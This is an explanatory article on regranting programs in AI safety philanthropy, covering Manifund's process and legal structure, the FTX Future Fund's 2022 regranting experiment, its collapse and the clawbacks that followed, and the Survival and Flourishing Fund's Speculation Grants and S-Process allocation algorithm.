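# Regranting programs in AI safety philanthropy

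## How regranting works and why donors use it

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, called a regrantor, who chooses, within limits, which projects to fund. Regrantors usually do this alongside another job. A program operator recruits the regrantors, checks the grants they propose and sends the payments.

Regranting in AI safety dates from 2022. In February of that year, the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced that it had invited 21 people to direct some of its money as independent part-time grantmakers. The fund ended when FTX collapsed that November, but other organizations still run regranting programs. Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, has run one every year since 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives around 40 people budgets for fast grants.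 Most of what is known about how these programs work comes from their operators, who are also raising money for them.

### One grant through the chain

In October 2023, Rob Long, who researches whether AI systems could be conscious, wanted to run some cheap experiments that needed an AI company's help, but he doubted whether he should ask. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, thought this hesitation was absurd. According to Manifund's fundraising appeal for 2026, Becker spent $7,200 on five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs.

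A donor gives to Manifold for Charity, the registered US charity behind Manifund, and can divide the money among regrantors or let Manifund do so. For the first round, announced in 2023, one anonymous donor put up $1.5 million, and 14 regrantors received between $50,000 and $400,000 each. A regrantor finds a project, or picks one from the proposals on the site, and writes an explanation of the grant. No committee votes on it. The grantee signs an agreement, Manifund's staff screen the grant, and the charity credits the money to the grantee's account on the site for withdrawal.

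Regranting programs do only limited screening and leave the regrantor to judge whether a project is good. According to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, staff check that a grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. The Future Fund looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and trouble with its tax-exempt status.

Formally, though, the charity decides. In a July 2026 copy of Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, the recipient acknowledges that the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant" and has only received a recommendation. The wording matters because, under US tax law, a charity is expected to keep control of the money it pays out. Manifund reserves the right to veto any grant for any reason, but promises to "strongly defer" to its regrantors.

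The charity is legally responsible for the grant and answers to the tax authorities, so it forbids spending on political campaigns and, in almost all cases, on lobbying. The contract passes most other risks to the grantee, who is solely responsible for the work and must compensate the charity for any claims that arise from it. The charity can demand money back if the grantee misuses it or stops working on the project, and it can ask for a progress report every six months. The regrantor, who in practice decides whether to make the grant, is not a party to the contract and has no obligations under it. Regrantors mostly risk their reputations, since Manifund publishes who made each grant and why.

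### Fiscal sponsorship

Long was an individual, and a lot of charitable money cannot easily reach individuals. Many wealthy Americans keep money they intend to give away in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Most of these funds pay only established charities, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*. A researcher between jobs or an organization a few weeks old would first have to find a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and pays out money for a project without its own charitable status. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) lists the sponsor's usual work as financial management, compliance and legal oversight.

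Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* describes two common fiscal sponsorship arrangements, comprehensive sponsorship and the pre-approved grant relationship. In the first, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs its staff. In the second, the project stays separate and the sponsor makes grants to it. Manifund's contract looks much more like the second, since it rules out any employment or agency relationship with the grantee.

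The funder still deals with the sponsor. The Bush Foundation, a funder in Minnesota, treats the sponsor as the official grantee and holds it to the terms of the grant (*Fiscal sponsorship information*). Regranting programs offer donors a similar convenience. A donor deals with one charity and gets one tax receipt, even if the money goes out as dozens of small payments to individuals. Making those payments without such a service can be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander, who ran the first round of his ACX Grants program in 2021, concluded that "sending money is terrible" and had Manifund handle the payouts in later rounds.

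### The alternatives

People giving away a large fortune usually hire program officers, full-time foundation staff who investigate possible grants and recommend them. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), mostly works this way, and its staff usually find grants through their own research. Program officers have time to investigate and colleagues who can object. But when Manifund announced its 2025 regrantors, it complained that program officers are each responsible for hundreds of grants and are often too busy to help the people they fund.

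At a committee fund, several people judge each proposal. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund that closed in August 2026, scored each proposal and funded those whose average score cleared a threshold, according to a commenter on Manifund's 2023 announcement who had experience of the fund. The commenter liked this system and thought regrantors should eventually work in teams too. Averaging protects a fund against one manager's bad idea, but it also rules out proposals that one manager loves and the others find only acceptable, which are the ones regranting is meant to fund.

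In an open call, anyone can apply, and staff or reviewers choose among the applications. The Future Fund ran one alongside its regranting program in early 2022, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that the open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, of which the fund accepted 69, or 4%. The open call took more than twice as much of the team's time per dollar granted as regranting did. Some of the time regranting saved was work shifted to the regrantors, whose hours the comparison leaves out.

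The case for regranting has to rest on who finds the projects and who picks them, because grantmaking can be fast without regrantors. Operators talk a great deal about speed, and Manifund can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its current calls for proposals. But BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, takes applications from anyone for grants of up to $20,000 and decides in five days on average, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A donor who only wants small grants to go out quickly could fund BlueDot's program instead.

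### The argument and what it assumes

The first argument for regranting is that people who work in a field know of colleagues, students and half-formed projects that a central funder cannot see. When the Future Fund launched its program, it wrote, "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." This matters more in AI safety than it might elsewhere, because several of the biggest funders do not take general applications. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, which together expect to give hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, mostly look for grantees themselves and are unlikely to notice someone outside their networks.

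There is some evidence for this premise. Beckstead and colleagues judged that most of the Future Fund's regrants were opportunities the fund would not have known about by default. That was the funder's own impression, about four months in, and other funders may already have known about these projects.

The case for regranting also assumes diminishing returns. Grantmakers fund the best projects they know of first, so each further grant tends to do less good than the one before. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will therefore do more good than a professional's last $100,000.

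An invented example shows how this could be true even if the professional is a much better grantmaker than the regrantors. Suppose the professional has $1 million and knows ten projects that need $100,000 each. The best would do 100 points' worth of good, the next 90, and so on down to 10, for a total of 550. Each of five part-time regrantors knows one project worth 60 points and another worth 35, which also need $100,000 each. If the professional drops the bottom five projects and gives each regrantor $100,000, 150 points are lost, but the regrantors' first picks add 300, and the total rises to 700. The regrantors' budgets have to stay small, however. If the whole million were split among them, they would fund their second picks too, and the total would be 475, which is worse than leaving all the money with the professional.

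How much of this applies to real grantmaking depends on how quickly the professional's options get worse as they make more grants, and nobody has measured that. A large research organization can often use another $100,000 about as well as the previous $100,000, so a funder with several such organizations to support may make a last grant nearly as good as its first.

The remaining premise is that adding regrantors is easier than hiring staff. People who would make good program officers in AI safety could usually be doing the research themselves, so hiring them uses up potential research time as well as money. Regrantors can make grants while keeping their day jobs. An operator can also start a regrantor on a small budget and increase it if the grants look good, which is a much smaller commitment than employing someone. In an early funding application, Manifold Markets, the prediction-market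 company from which Manifund grew, described the shortage of full-time grantmakers as a bottleneck and hoped that some regrantors would later do the job full-time.

Regrantors do not always use the budgets they are given. More than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants by June 2022. Manifund wants its regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work, and the people with the best judgment often do not have that much time.

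If all of this holds, and the operator can also tell good regrantors from bad, a donor should move some money from central grantmakers to many individuals. Manifund calls choosing who gets the budgets the most important decision that it and its donors face. In the invented example, if three of the five regrantors choose projects worth 5 points instead of 60, the group adds 135 points, less than the 150 the professional gave up. Raising the budgets of regrantors who do well helps only if someone can recognize a good grant soon after it is made, and research grants can take years to show results.

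The argument also depends on regrantors funding work that larger funders would not. For this reason, Manifund asks them to look for small, local grants and is less keen on organizations that have already raised $1 million. Finally, the argument depends on screening to stop harmful grants, which is harder when dozens of people can each act alone.

### Earlier models

Regranting borrows from venture capital, where firms give well-connected scouts small sums to invest on the firm's behalf. Manifund's *YC W24 Application*, written for a startup accelerator, describes its program as similar to "a venture scout program for charitable grants." Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, found that scout programs and rapid grants both spread in science funding after 2020. These funders tend to back a project if one reviewer strongly favors it, even without a majority. Asparouhova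 was enthusiastic about them but noted that their long-term impact was still unknown.

Operators also look back to Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up in 2020 to fund COVID-19 research. In the founders' survey of recipients, which Cowen excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. Recipients had reason to overstate the grant's effect, since their funder was asking. Asparouhova classes Fast Grants as a rapid grant program, separate from scouts, and it is a much stronger precedent for moving quickly than for giving individuals their own budgets.

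### How much money moves this way

Regranting is a very small part of AI safety funding. The Manifund bulletin, last updated on November 1, 2026, reports about $5.9 million in donations through Manifund in 2025, compared with about $409 million from Coefficient Giving. The average Manifund project received around $41,000 and the average Coefficient grant was nearly $1.8 million, so the two mostly do not compete for the same projects.

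Coefficient's total comes from the public grant lists of two of its funds and leaves out grants it has not published. Manifund's total covers everything that passed through the platform, including money from donors who chose projects themselves. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million in 2025, roughly half a cent for every dollar from Coefficient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's regranting program is larger, with combined budgets of about $20 million, though some of that money may go unspent.

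### Why interest revived in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. About half of its staff take part in a program for donating their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company's matching scheme could increase by $53 billion. The founders' separate promises to give away 80% of their equity are not legally binding. Little of this stock can be donated yet because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

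Regranting lets new donors at Anthropic delegate their giving to someone other than Coefficient Giving. These donors have demanding jobs, and the easy course is to hand the money to an established adviser. "The challenge is that deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, president of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, said in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). But Coefficient has itself asked for more funders who can correct its blind spots, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) pointed out that this works only if Anthropic's employees don't leave their decisions to Coefficient.

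Manifund also wants some of them as regrantors. It says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good judgment about projects but, until now, no money to give. In 2026 it began asking such people to fund part of their own budgets, and it invites anyone who can donate at least $50,000 to become a self-funded regrantor. Someone who spends only their own money is using Manifund as a fiscal sponsor and not really regranting, since no donor has delegated anything to them.

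Money from AI company staff creates a conflict of interest for AI safety groups that exist to scrutinize those companies. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and the Astralis Foundation refuses donations from employees of major AI companies.

The stock that Anthropic's employees have pledged is also worth far more than anything regranting has handled. Manifund hoped to raise between $2 million and $5 million for its 2026 program. If 1% of the pledged stock went to regrantors, they would have $230 million to give away, more than a hundred times what Manifund's regrantors gave in 2025. An operator with about two full-time staff would have to find many more people it could trust with a budget.

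## The FTX Future Fund's regranting experiment, 2022

The FTX Future Fund announced its regranting program in February 2022 as an experiment meant "to decisively test whether this kind of program works." Its staff published one set of results that summer and planned a fuller review for October. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the review does not seem to have come out. The best evidence on the program is therefore the staff's own summer assessment, written about ten weeks after most regrantors had started.

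### The design

The first 21 regrantors typically had budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars. In early April the fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors and lowered the smallest budgets to $100,000, with more budgets near the bottom of the range than the top. It set aside over $100 million in all. Regrantors had about six months to spend their share before it expired.

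Regrantors worked almost entirely alone. They thought of the grants, dealt with the grantees and were responsible for the quality of their choices, while the fund's staff gave some basic guidance, approved the grants and paid them. Beckstead and colleagues reported that approval usually took no more than 72 hours. Staff considered possible harm, conflicts of interest and how a grant might affect the community of people already working on these problems. They were also less willing to approve organizations already supported by other funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The fund's leaders, who belonged to the movement, wanted regrantors with ideas the fund would otherwise miss, and they kept the list of regrantors private.

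The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later financed a project that the regrantor had funded first, and regrantors who did well could get more money to give away. Paying people for volume encourages them to spend, as does giving them a budget that expires. The bonus for later support from the fund should have discouraged bad grants, since bad projects were unlikely to win that support. But it also encouraged regrantors to pick projects the staff would like, although the program was meant to fund what the staff overlooked. The fund did not publish the formula, so it is hard to tell how strong these incentives were. When Manifund started its own program in 2023, its regrantors were volunteers, and one of its founders suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad.

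### Grant recommenders

The fund also tried a weaker version of the role. More than 50 "grant recommenders" could send in suggestions through a short form, and staff gave their opinions some weight, but they had no budgets. The fund decided partly at random who took part in which version. Beckstead and colleagues said they wanted to try several designs and hoped the randomness would cause less resentment among people who got a smaller role or none.

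Randomly deciding who got a budget and who could only recommend grants could have shown whether the budgets made a difference. This is otherwise very hard to tell, because people who receive budgets are usually chosen for their judgment or their contacts. With a random split, the two groups should be similar at the start, so any large difference between the grants they bring in is probably due to the budget. The fund could have counted how many projects each group found and how many of those it had never heard of, then checked how the projects turned out a few years later. If recommenders had done about as well as regrantors, the fund could have kept control of its money and asked more people for recommendations.

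The fund does not appear to have published any such analysis. Its summer figures do not separate recommenders' grants from regrantors', and it never explained how much of the assignment was random. In a comment on the results, Parker Whitfill asked how much causal analysis the fund was planning. He suggested, for example, treating regrantors like judges who receive cases at random, which economists often do to measure how much the decision-maker affects the outcome. He also suggested comparing projects that had just passed a scoring threshold with projects that had just missed it. These methods would have required someone to assess both the rejected and the funded applications years later. The team resigned about six weeks after the trial was due to end.

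Even a complete dataset might not have shown which group chose grants better. A few very large grants made up most of the money, so one good or bad choice among them could have decided the comparison.

### What the regrantors funded

By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead and colleagues broke them down by how the fund had found them:

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff's own grants |
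|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 168 ($31M) | 69 ($27M) | 25 ($73M) |
| AI | 60 ($11M) | 15 ($5M) | 1 ($5M) |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 ($1M) | 16 ($12M) | 3 ($18M) |
| Under $50,000 | 110 ($2M) | 6 (under $1M) | 3 (under $1M) |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 ($7M) | 49 ($12M) | 6 ($2M) |
| $500,000 or more | 11 ($23M) | 14 ($15M) | 16 ($71M) |

Regrantors made nearly four fifths of the fund's AI grants but accounted for only a little over half of its AI spending. AI was their largest area, at about a third of their money. They also gave $7 million to effective altruism itself, including student groups and office space, and $5 million to economic growth.

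The program made many small grants and a few large ones. About two thirds of the regrants were for less than $50,000. These averaged around $20,000 and totaled $2 million, about 6% of the money. More than 20 of them paid promising university students between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research. People who argue for regranting usually have these small grants in mind. The 11 largest regrants made up nearly three quarters of the money. The biggest that the fund made public was $5 million to Ought, a research organization that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. That grant probably accounts for almost half of the AI total, which would mean the other 59 AI grants averaged about $100,000.

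A copy of the fund's public grant list from July 2022, *ftx grants*, lists more of the AI regrants. Regrantors funded prizes for several competitions, including $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and $50,000 for detecting hidden behavior that certain inputs trigger in a neural network. They gave $95,000 to help create Apart Research, an organization meant to bring new people into AI safety, and up to $490,000 for a summer program that would teach machine learning and safety to as many as 100 students. Some regrants outside AI were more unusual. One gave $150,000 to Moncef Slaoui, who had directed the US government's COVID-19 vaccine program, to write his memoir, and another paid for a master's degree in architecture for a student who wanted to build shelters to protect civilization.

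The list is far from complete. Its 46 regrants total about $14.5 million, less than half of what regrantors had committed by June. Only five are for $500,000 or more, and those total $9.5 million. So about six of the largest regrants, worth some $13 million, were missing from the public list in July. The fund may have added some later, but at the time an outsider could not have checked where most of the money was going.

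### The comparison with the open call

The fund's team of about five people spent more than twice as much time per dollar on the open call as on regranting. Regrants averaged around $185,000 and open-call grants more than $380,000, so an open-call grant must have taken, on average, more than four times as much staff time as a regrant.

Some of the gap came from how the fund ran the open call. Initial reviewers scored the roughly 1,700 applications out of ten. About 20% scored six or more, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or roughly 60 grants. Another 23% or so, nearly 400 applications, scored between four and six and produced only about five grants, judging by the fund's rounded percentages. Yet Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they spent a lot of their time debating borderline cases. If they had rejected everything below six after the first reading, they would have lost perhaps eight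 or nine of their 69 grants and saved a good deal of work. They planned to spend less time on such cases in any future round and to hand more of the reviewing to contractors or regrantors.

Regranting probably could have improved as well. Much of the staff time in its first months had gone into designing the program, work the fund would not have had to repeat.

Staff time per dollar is also an odd way to compare the two. It makes any program that gives large grants look efficient, since checking a $5 million grant does not take a hundred times as long as checking a $50,000 one. The 110 smallest regrants hardly affect the figure, although they must have taken a fair amount of time. The measure also leaves out applicants' time, as Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the comments. If each of the 1,700 applications took only two hours to write, together they took 3,400 hours, over a year and a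 half of full-time work, and 96% of the applicants received no funding. Regranting avoids most of this waste because the regrantor usually makes the first contact.

The open call did better than regranting in biosecurity, leading to 16 grants worth $12 million, while regrantors found 11 worth about $1 million. It also reached some people outside the fund's usual circles, such as Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, who received $1.5 million for research on AI alignment. The fund had hoped for many more outsiders, especially founders of technology companies, and was disappointed that most of the good applications came from people already in the field. But it had accepted applications for only three weeks. One commenter doubted that someone with a full-time job could come up with a fundable project in that time. Another, who followed FTX's founder on Twitter, first heard of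 the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. A longer call with more publicity might have compared better with regranting.

### How much did the regrantors add?

The fund's staff were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. They thought the regrants looked about as good as the fund's other grants, and estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight.

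That estimate is compatible with the staff's claim that most of the regrants were new to them. A funder can approve of a project it would never have found, so the staff could have needed regrantors even for grants they would have approved themselves. The 80% estimate also counts dollars, while the claim about new projects counts grants. This makes a big difference because two thirds of the grants account for only 6% of the money.

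The two figures can be the same even when regrantors add very different amounts of new funding. Suppose regrantors make one grant of $800,000 and nine small grants totaling $200,000. In one case, the fund already knew about the large project and wanted to support it, but had never heard of the nine small ones and would have turned them down. In another, the fund had heard of none of the ten, but would have approved only the large one once someone pointed it out. In both cases, most of the grants are new to the fund, and it would have been happy to make 80% of them by value. But the regrantors added $200,000 of new grants in the first case and $1 million in the second.

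The Future Fund's real figures allow almost as wide a range. The 110 smallest regrants would be a majority by themselves, so the fund could have known about nearly all the projects that received the other $29 million. It certainly came across some of them in other ways. Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company, received $1 million through a regrant and $500,000 directly from the fund, and Beckstead and colleagues named it among the interesting proposals from the open call. ALTER, an AI safety research organization, is on the grant list for both a regrant and a larger grant that staff recommended. These are only two cases, though, and most of the very large regrants are not on the list.

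The 80% estimate suggests that the regrantors were more useful for finding projects than for judging them. Staff might not have approved the remaining 20% or so of the money, roughly $6 million, without the regrantors' judgment. Nobody has reported how those grants turned out compared with the rest, though that comparison would be the best available evidence on whether a funder should trust regrantors over its own staff. Deferring to regrantors also helped with the other 80%, because staff could approve those grants without investigating each one, which must account for a large part of the time they saved.

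Braden Leach's grant shows how regrantors can add value by finding projects. Leach was a law student at Berkeley who had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor came across it and wrote to Leach, proposing a $175,000 grant to work on biosecurity full-time after graduating. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned down a law firm's offer that would not have stayed open long. The fund's staff might well have approved the project if they had read the paper themselves, but they had no reason to read it.

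If most of regranting's benefit comes from finding projects, a funder might get it without giving anyone a budget. The fund tried the cheapest version of this, a public form where anyone could recommend a grant, but dropped it because the suggestions were less useful than it had hoped. That counts slightly in favor of regranting. People may search harder when they have money to give and earn something for a good choice. But the form was open to everyone, while the fund had picked most of its regrantors for their knowledge and contacts, so the difference might be due more to the people than to the budgets. A comparison between regrantors and recommenders would have separated these two explanations.

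More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. Most of these had held their budgets for only about ten weeks of the six months, so some were surely still looking for grants to make. The active regrantors must have made around three grants each, and a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund's good opinion of regranting was therefore based on its most active regrantors. A donor who gave regrantors $100 million in the same way could expect much of it to sit unused for months.

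The staff thought the program showed promise at launching new projects and bringing in new people, but that it was too early to judge. Few of the regrants looked harmful or wasteful to them, though they thought their screening might also have blocked some good grants.

### The total

Manifund wrote in its 2023 launch announcement that the Future Fund "ended up distributing ~$100m" through regranting. This is almost certainly too high.

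The fund's last figures, repeated in ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), are for September 1, 2022, when about a month of the program was left. Staff had committed over $160 million and regrantors over $50 million. Regrantors had added about $20 million between mid-June and the end of August, and at that pace they would have finished a little below $60 million. The approaching deadline may have caused a rush, but to reach $100 million, they would have had to commit nearly as much in September as in all the months before it.

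Manifund's figure probably comes from the $100 million the fund had set aside for regrantors, but it could also be a rough total for the whole fund. In a December 2022 reply to *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (Smith, 2022), Marcus Abramovitch guessed that the fund's publicly listed grants totaled around $100 million, then added them up and got $132.7 million.

Even the $50 million figure covers money that regrantors had promised but the fund had not necessarily paid by the time FTX failed.

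### The collapse

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday, November 10, 2022, according to Fortune (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had been funding them. They expected the fund to leave many of its promised grants unpaid. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions as private individuals.

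Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund for fees and living costs. Howcroft (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, that the money had not arrived by November. Kettnaker's college allowed until January 31 to find another source, but Kettnaker found none and left the day after the deadline. The article doesn't make clear whether a regrantor was involved, and most accounts of the collapse treat all of the fund's grants alike. Who had picked the grantees made no difference to them, because FTX was to pay every grant.

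Regranting had spread the fund's decisions among more than 100 people, but all of the money still came from one donor. In April 2022, a regrantor could disagree with the fund's staff about almost any project but still depended completely on the solvency of a cryptocurrency exchange. Grantees who had turned down other offers because the Future Fund moved so quickly were especially exposed to the exchange's failure.

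Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered some replacement funding, inviting people who had lost FTX grants to apply. There seems to be no public count of how many regrants went unpaid or how many of those grantees found money elsewhere.

### Claims on money already paid

Grantees who had already received their money faced the risk of having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its bankruptcy estate collects what it can to repay creditors, and this can include money the company gave away. Howcroft wrote that the estate may demand the return of payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which is usually called a clawback. For FTX, that period began around August 13, 2022. Earlier grants were also at risk, because the estate can recover much older payments if the company was insolvent when it made them and received nothing in return.

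FTX's donations were an obvious target for recovery in its bankruptcy. The company had publicly promised its foundation at least 1% of its fee income, but the FTX Examiner (2024), whom the bankruptcy court had appointed to review the investigations into the company, reported that the grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations. By January 2023 the new management was asking for donations back, though AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried’s Charitable Donations* (2023) noted that recipients had already spent some of the money and that the gifts were hard to trace. In February, FTX asked all recipients of payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month and warned that it might sue those who refused.

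For months grantees had little idea how serious this was. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft in April 2023 that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Many planned to wait. Another grantee, who had received more than $150,000, was already trying to return it.

The estate pursued the largest donations first. Its lawyers contacted more than 300 nonprofits, which had received over $200 million between them. By March 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 of these without going to court, or roughly $1.4 million from each, about seven times the size of an average regrant. The lawyers decided that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than the donations were worth.

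Small grantees still had reason to worry. Molly, who followed the case for Open Philanthropy's legal team, reported in *FTX Examiner Report* that many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back, but did not know what cutoff the lawyers used. About two thirds of the regrants were under $50,000. Such a letter is alarming for a student who has already spent a $15,000 grant on rent, even if no lawsuit follows.

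The largest settlement affecting this community was with Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects. *Habryka's quick takes* cites a court filing in which the American charity agreed to repay all $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022. With the British charity's share, the total was $26.8 million. In return, the FTX estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Effective Ventures announced that it had already secured the money and that its projects would not have to contribute. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying.

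Most of the American charity's money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which the Future Fund's staff had chosen themselves. Effective Ventures had passed some of its FTX money on to smaller recipients, and the filing described suing many of them as uneconomical. These recipients were not the Future Fund's regrantees, but suing a regrantee over a $30,000 grant would cost about as much.

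An intermediary between FTX and the final recipient could sometimes protect the recipient from the FTX estate's claims. GiveWell, which recommends charities that work mainly on global health, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another nonprofit and sent it on to its top charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the other nonprofit each repay half, less their legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, after which the estate could no longer pursue the charities. Researchers whom the Future Fund had paid directly had no such intermediary to settle on their behalf.

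Some organizations that returned money may have been able to recover part of it. *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*, an anonymous post on the movement's online forum, warned that they could probably do this only if they had not agreed otherwise in a settlement, and urged them to get legal advice first.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, counted more than thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, several of them against political committees and nonprofits. After the deadline passed, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* said that grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Demand letters and negotiations did not extend the deadline.

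Grantees outside the United States could not be quite as sure. One in New Zealand, where the time limit is six years, said the risk would last until then but doubted that the estate's American lawyers would hire local lawyers over such a small grant. Another former grantee waited for the deadline and then gave the whole grant to GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly.

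## Speculation Grants: budgets that rise or fall with a later evaluation

The Future Fund collapsed before anyone could find out how well its regrantors had chosen grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started a regranting program the same year, evaluates its regrantors within months. These regrantors, called Speculators, each have a budget of Jaan Tallinn's money from which they can approve fast grants, called Speculation Grants. In the fund's next main grant round, a group of evaluators values these grants, and the fund raises or lowers each Speculator's budget accordingly. The evaluations come from the S-Process, the algorithm the fund also uses to divide the money in its main rounds.

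### The S-Process

The S in S-Process stands for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators took part in 2025. For each application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each extra dollar would do. The curve falls as the project covers its most urgent needs, until more money would be of no use. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing the value of letting each one direct another dollar. The software then simulates spending the money, sending each evaluator's next dollar wherever that evaluator thinks it will do the most good.

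Evaluators often like the same projects, so the algorithm has to stop them from paying for the same thing twice. Suppose two evaluators have $100,000 each, and both want to give $60,000 to project X. The first would give the other $40,000 to project Y, and the second would give it to project Z. If the fund simply added up their choices, X would get $120,000, twice what either evaluator thinks it should have. The algorithm therefore refunds $30,000 to each evaluator, who spends it on their next best option, which is Y for the first and Z for the second.

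| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refunds | $120,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| After refunds | $60,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| If the second evaluator hides an interest in X | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The last row shows a weakness. If the second evaluator pretends not to care about X, the first pays for all of it, and Z gets $30,000 more. Evaluators discuss their valuations during the round, and Tallinn can defer less to anyone who seems to be pretending, so this may not happen much. The same problem arises between donors, who might each hope that another will pay for a project they all like. Lightcone Commons, a newer funding platform built on the same work, promises donors that they will "split the bill fairly."

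Because evaluators spend their shares separately, a project can do well if one of them loves it and the rest are indifferent, or even opposed. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation. The fund also gave the group's average opinion some weight by adding a simulated evaluator whose curves were the mean of everyone else's. That simulated evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025.

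The results are only recommendations. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not endorse.

### Money before the round

A main round takes six to eight months. In 2026 the fund accepted applications until April 22, published its recommendations on September 30 and expected to pay by the end of the year. An organization that would run out of money in June could not wait that long.

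The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began these fast grants in 2022, with about 20 volunteers, called Speculators, sharing around $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, about 40 Speculators had around $20 million, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. The average budget had grown from roughly $200,000 to $500,000. A typical budget was $400,000, so a few were probably much larger. Eighteen Speculators have agreed to be named, including the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

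A Speculator can approve a grant alone and only has to tell the others about it. The decision can come within a week of the application, though the fund sets no deadline. Most organizations get the money within a month of approval. Applicants still have to complete the full application for the main round, because the evaluators will need it later.

Speculators never hold any money. The fund describes a Speculator's budget as "just an entry in a spreadsheet" that shows how much weight it plans to give that person's suggestions. Most of the grants come from its donor-advised fund, which Tallinn pays into. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handles some others, such as grants to businesses.

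### How a grant settles

When a Speculator approves a grant, the fund subtracts the amount from that person's budget and records an "impact future," a non-binding plan to restore some of the budget later, depending on how the evaluators value the grant. The fund calls this adjustment "settlement."

After the evaluators enter their valuations for the next main round, the software runs the S-Process again in an evaluation mode, with Tallinn as the only donor. If the Speculator is also an evaluator, the software leaves out their opinions. It scales all the values so that the most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar counts as $1 or less.

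If *Y* is the size of the fast grant and *B* is the amount that Tallinn sets aside for restoring Speculators' budgets in that round, then:

- First-dollar value: *v* = the total value of the first *Y* dollars that the round would give the project
- Normalizer: *n* = *B* ÷ the sum of *v* over all the grants being settled
- Settlement value: *s* = *n* × *v*
- New budget = old budget − *Y* + *s*

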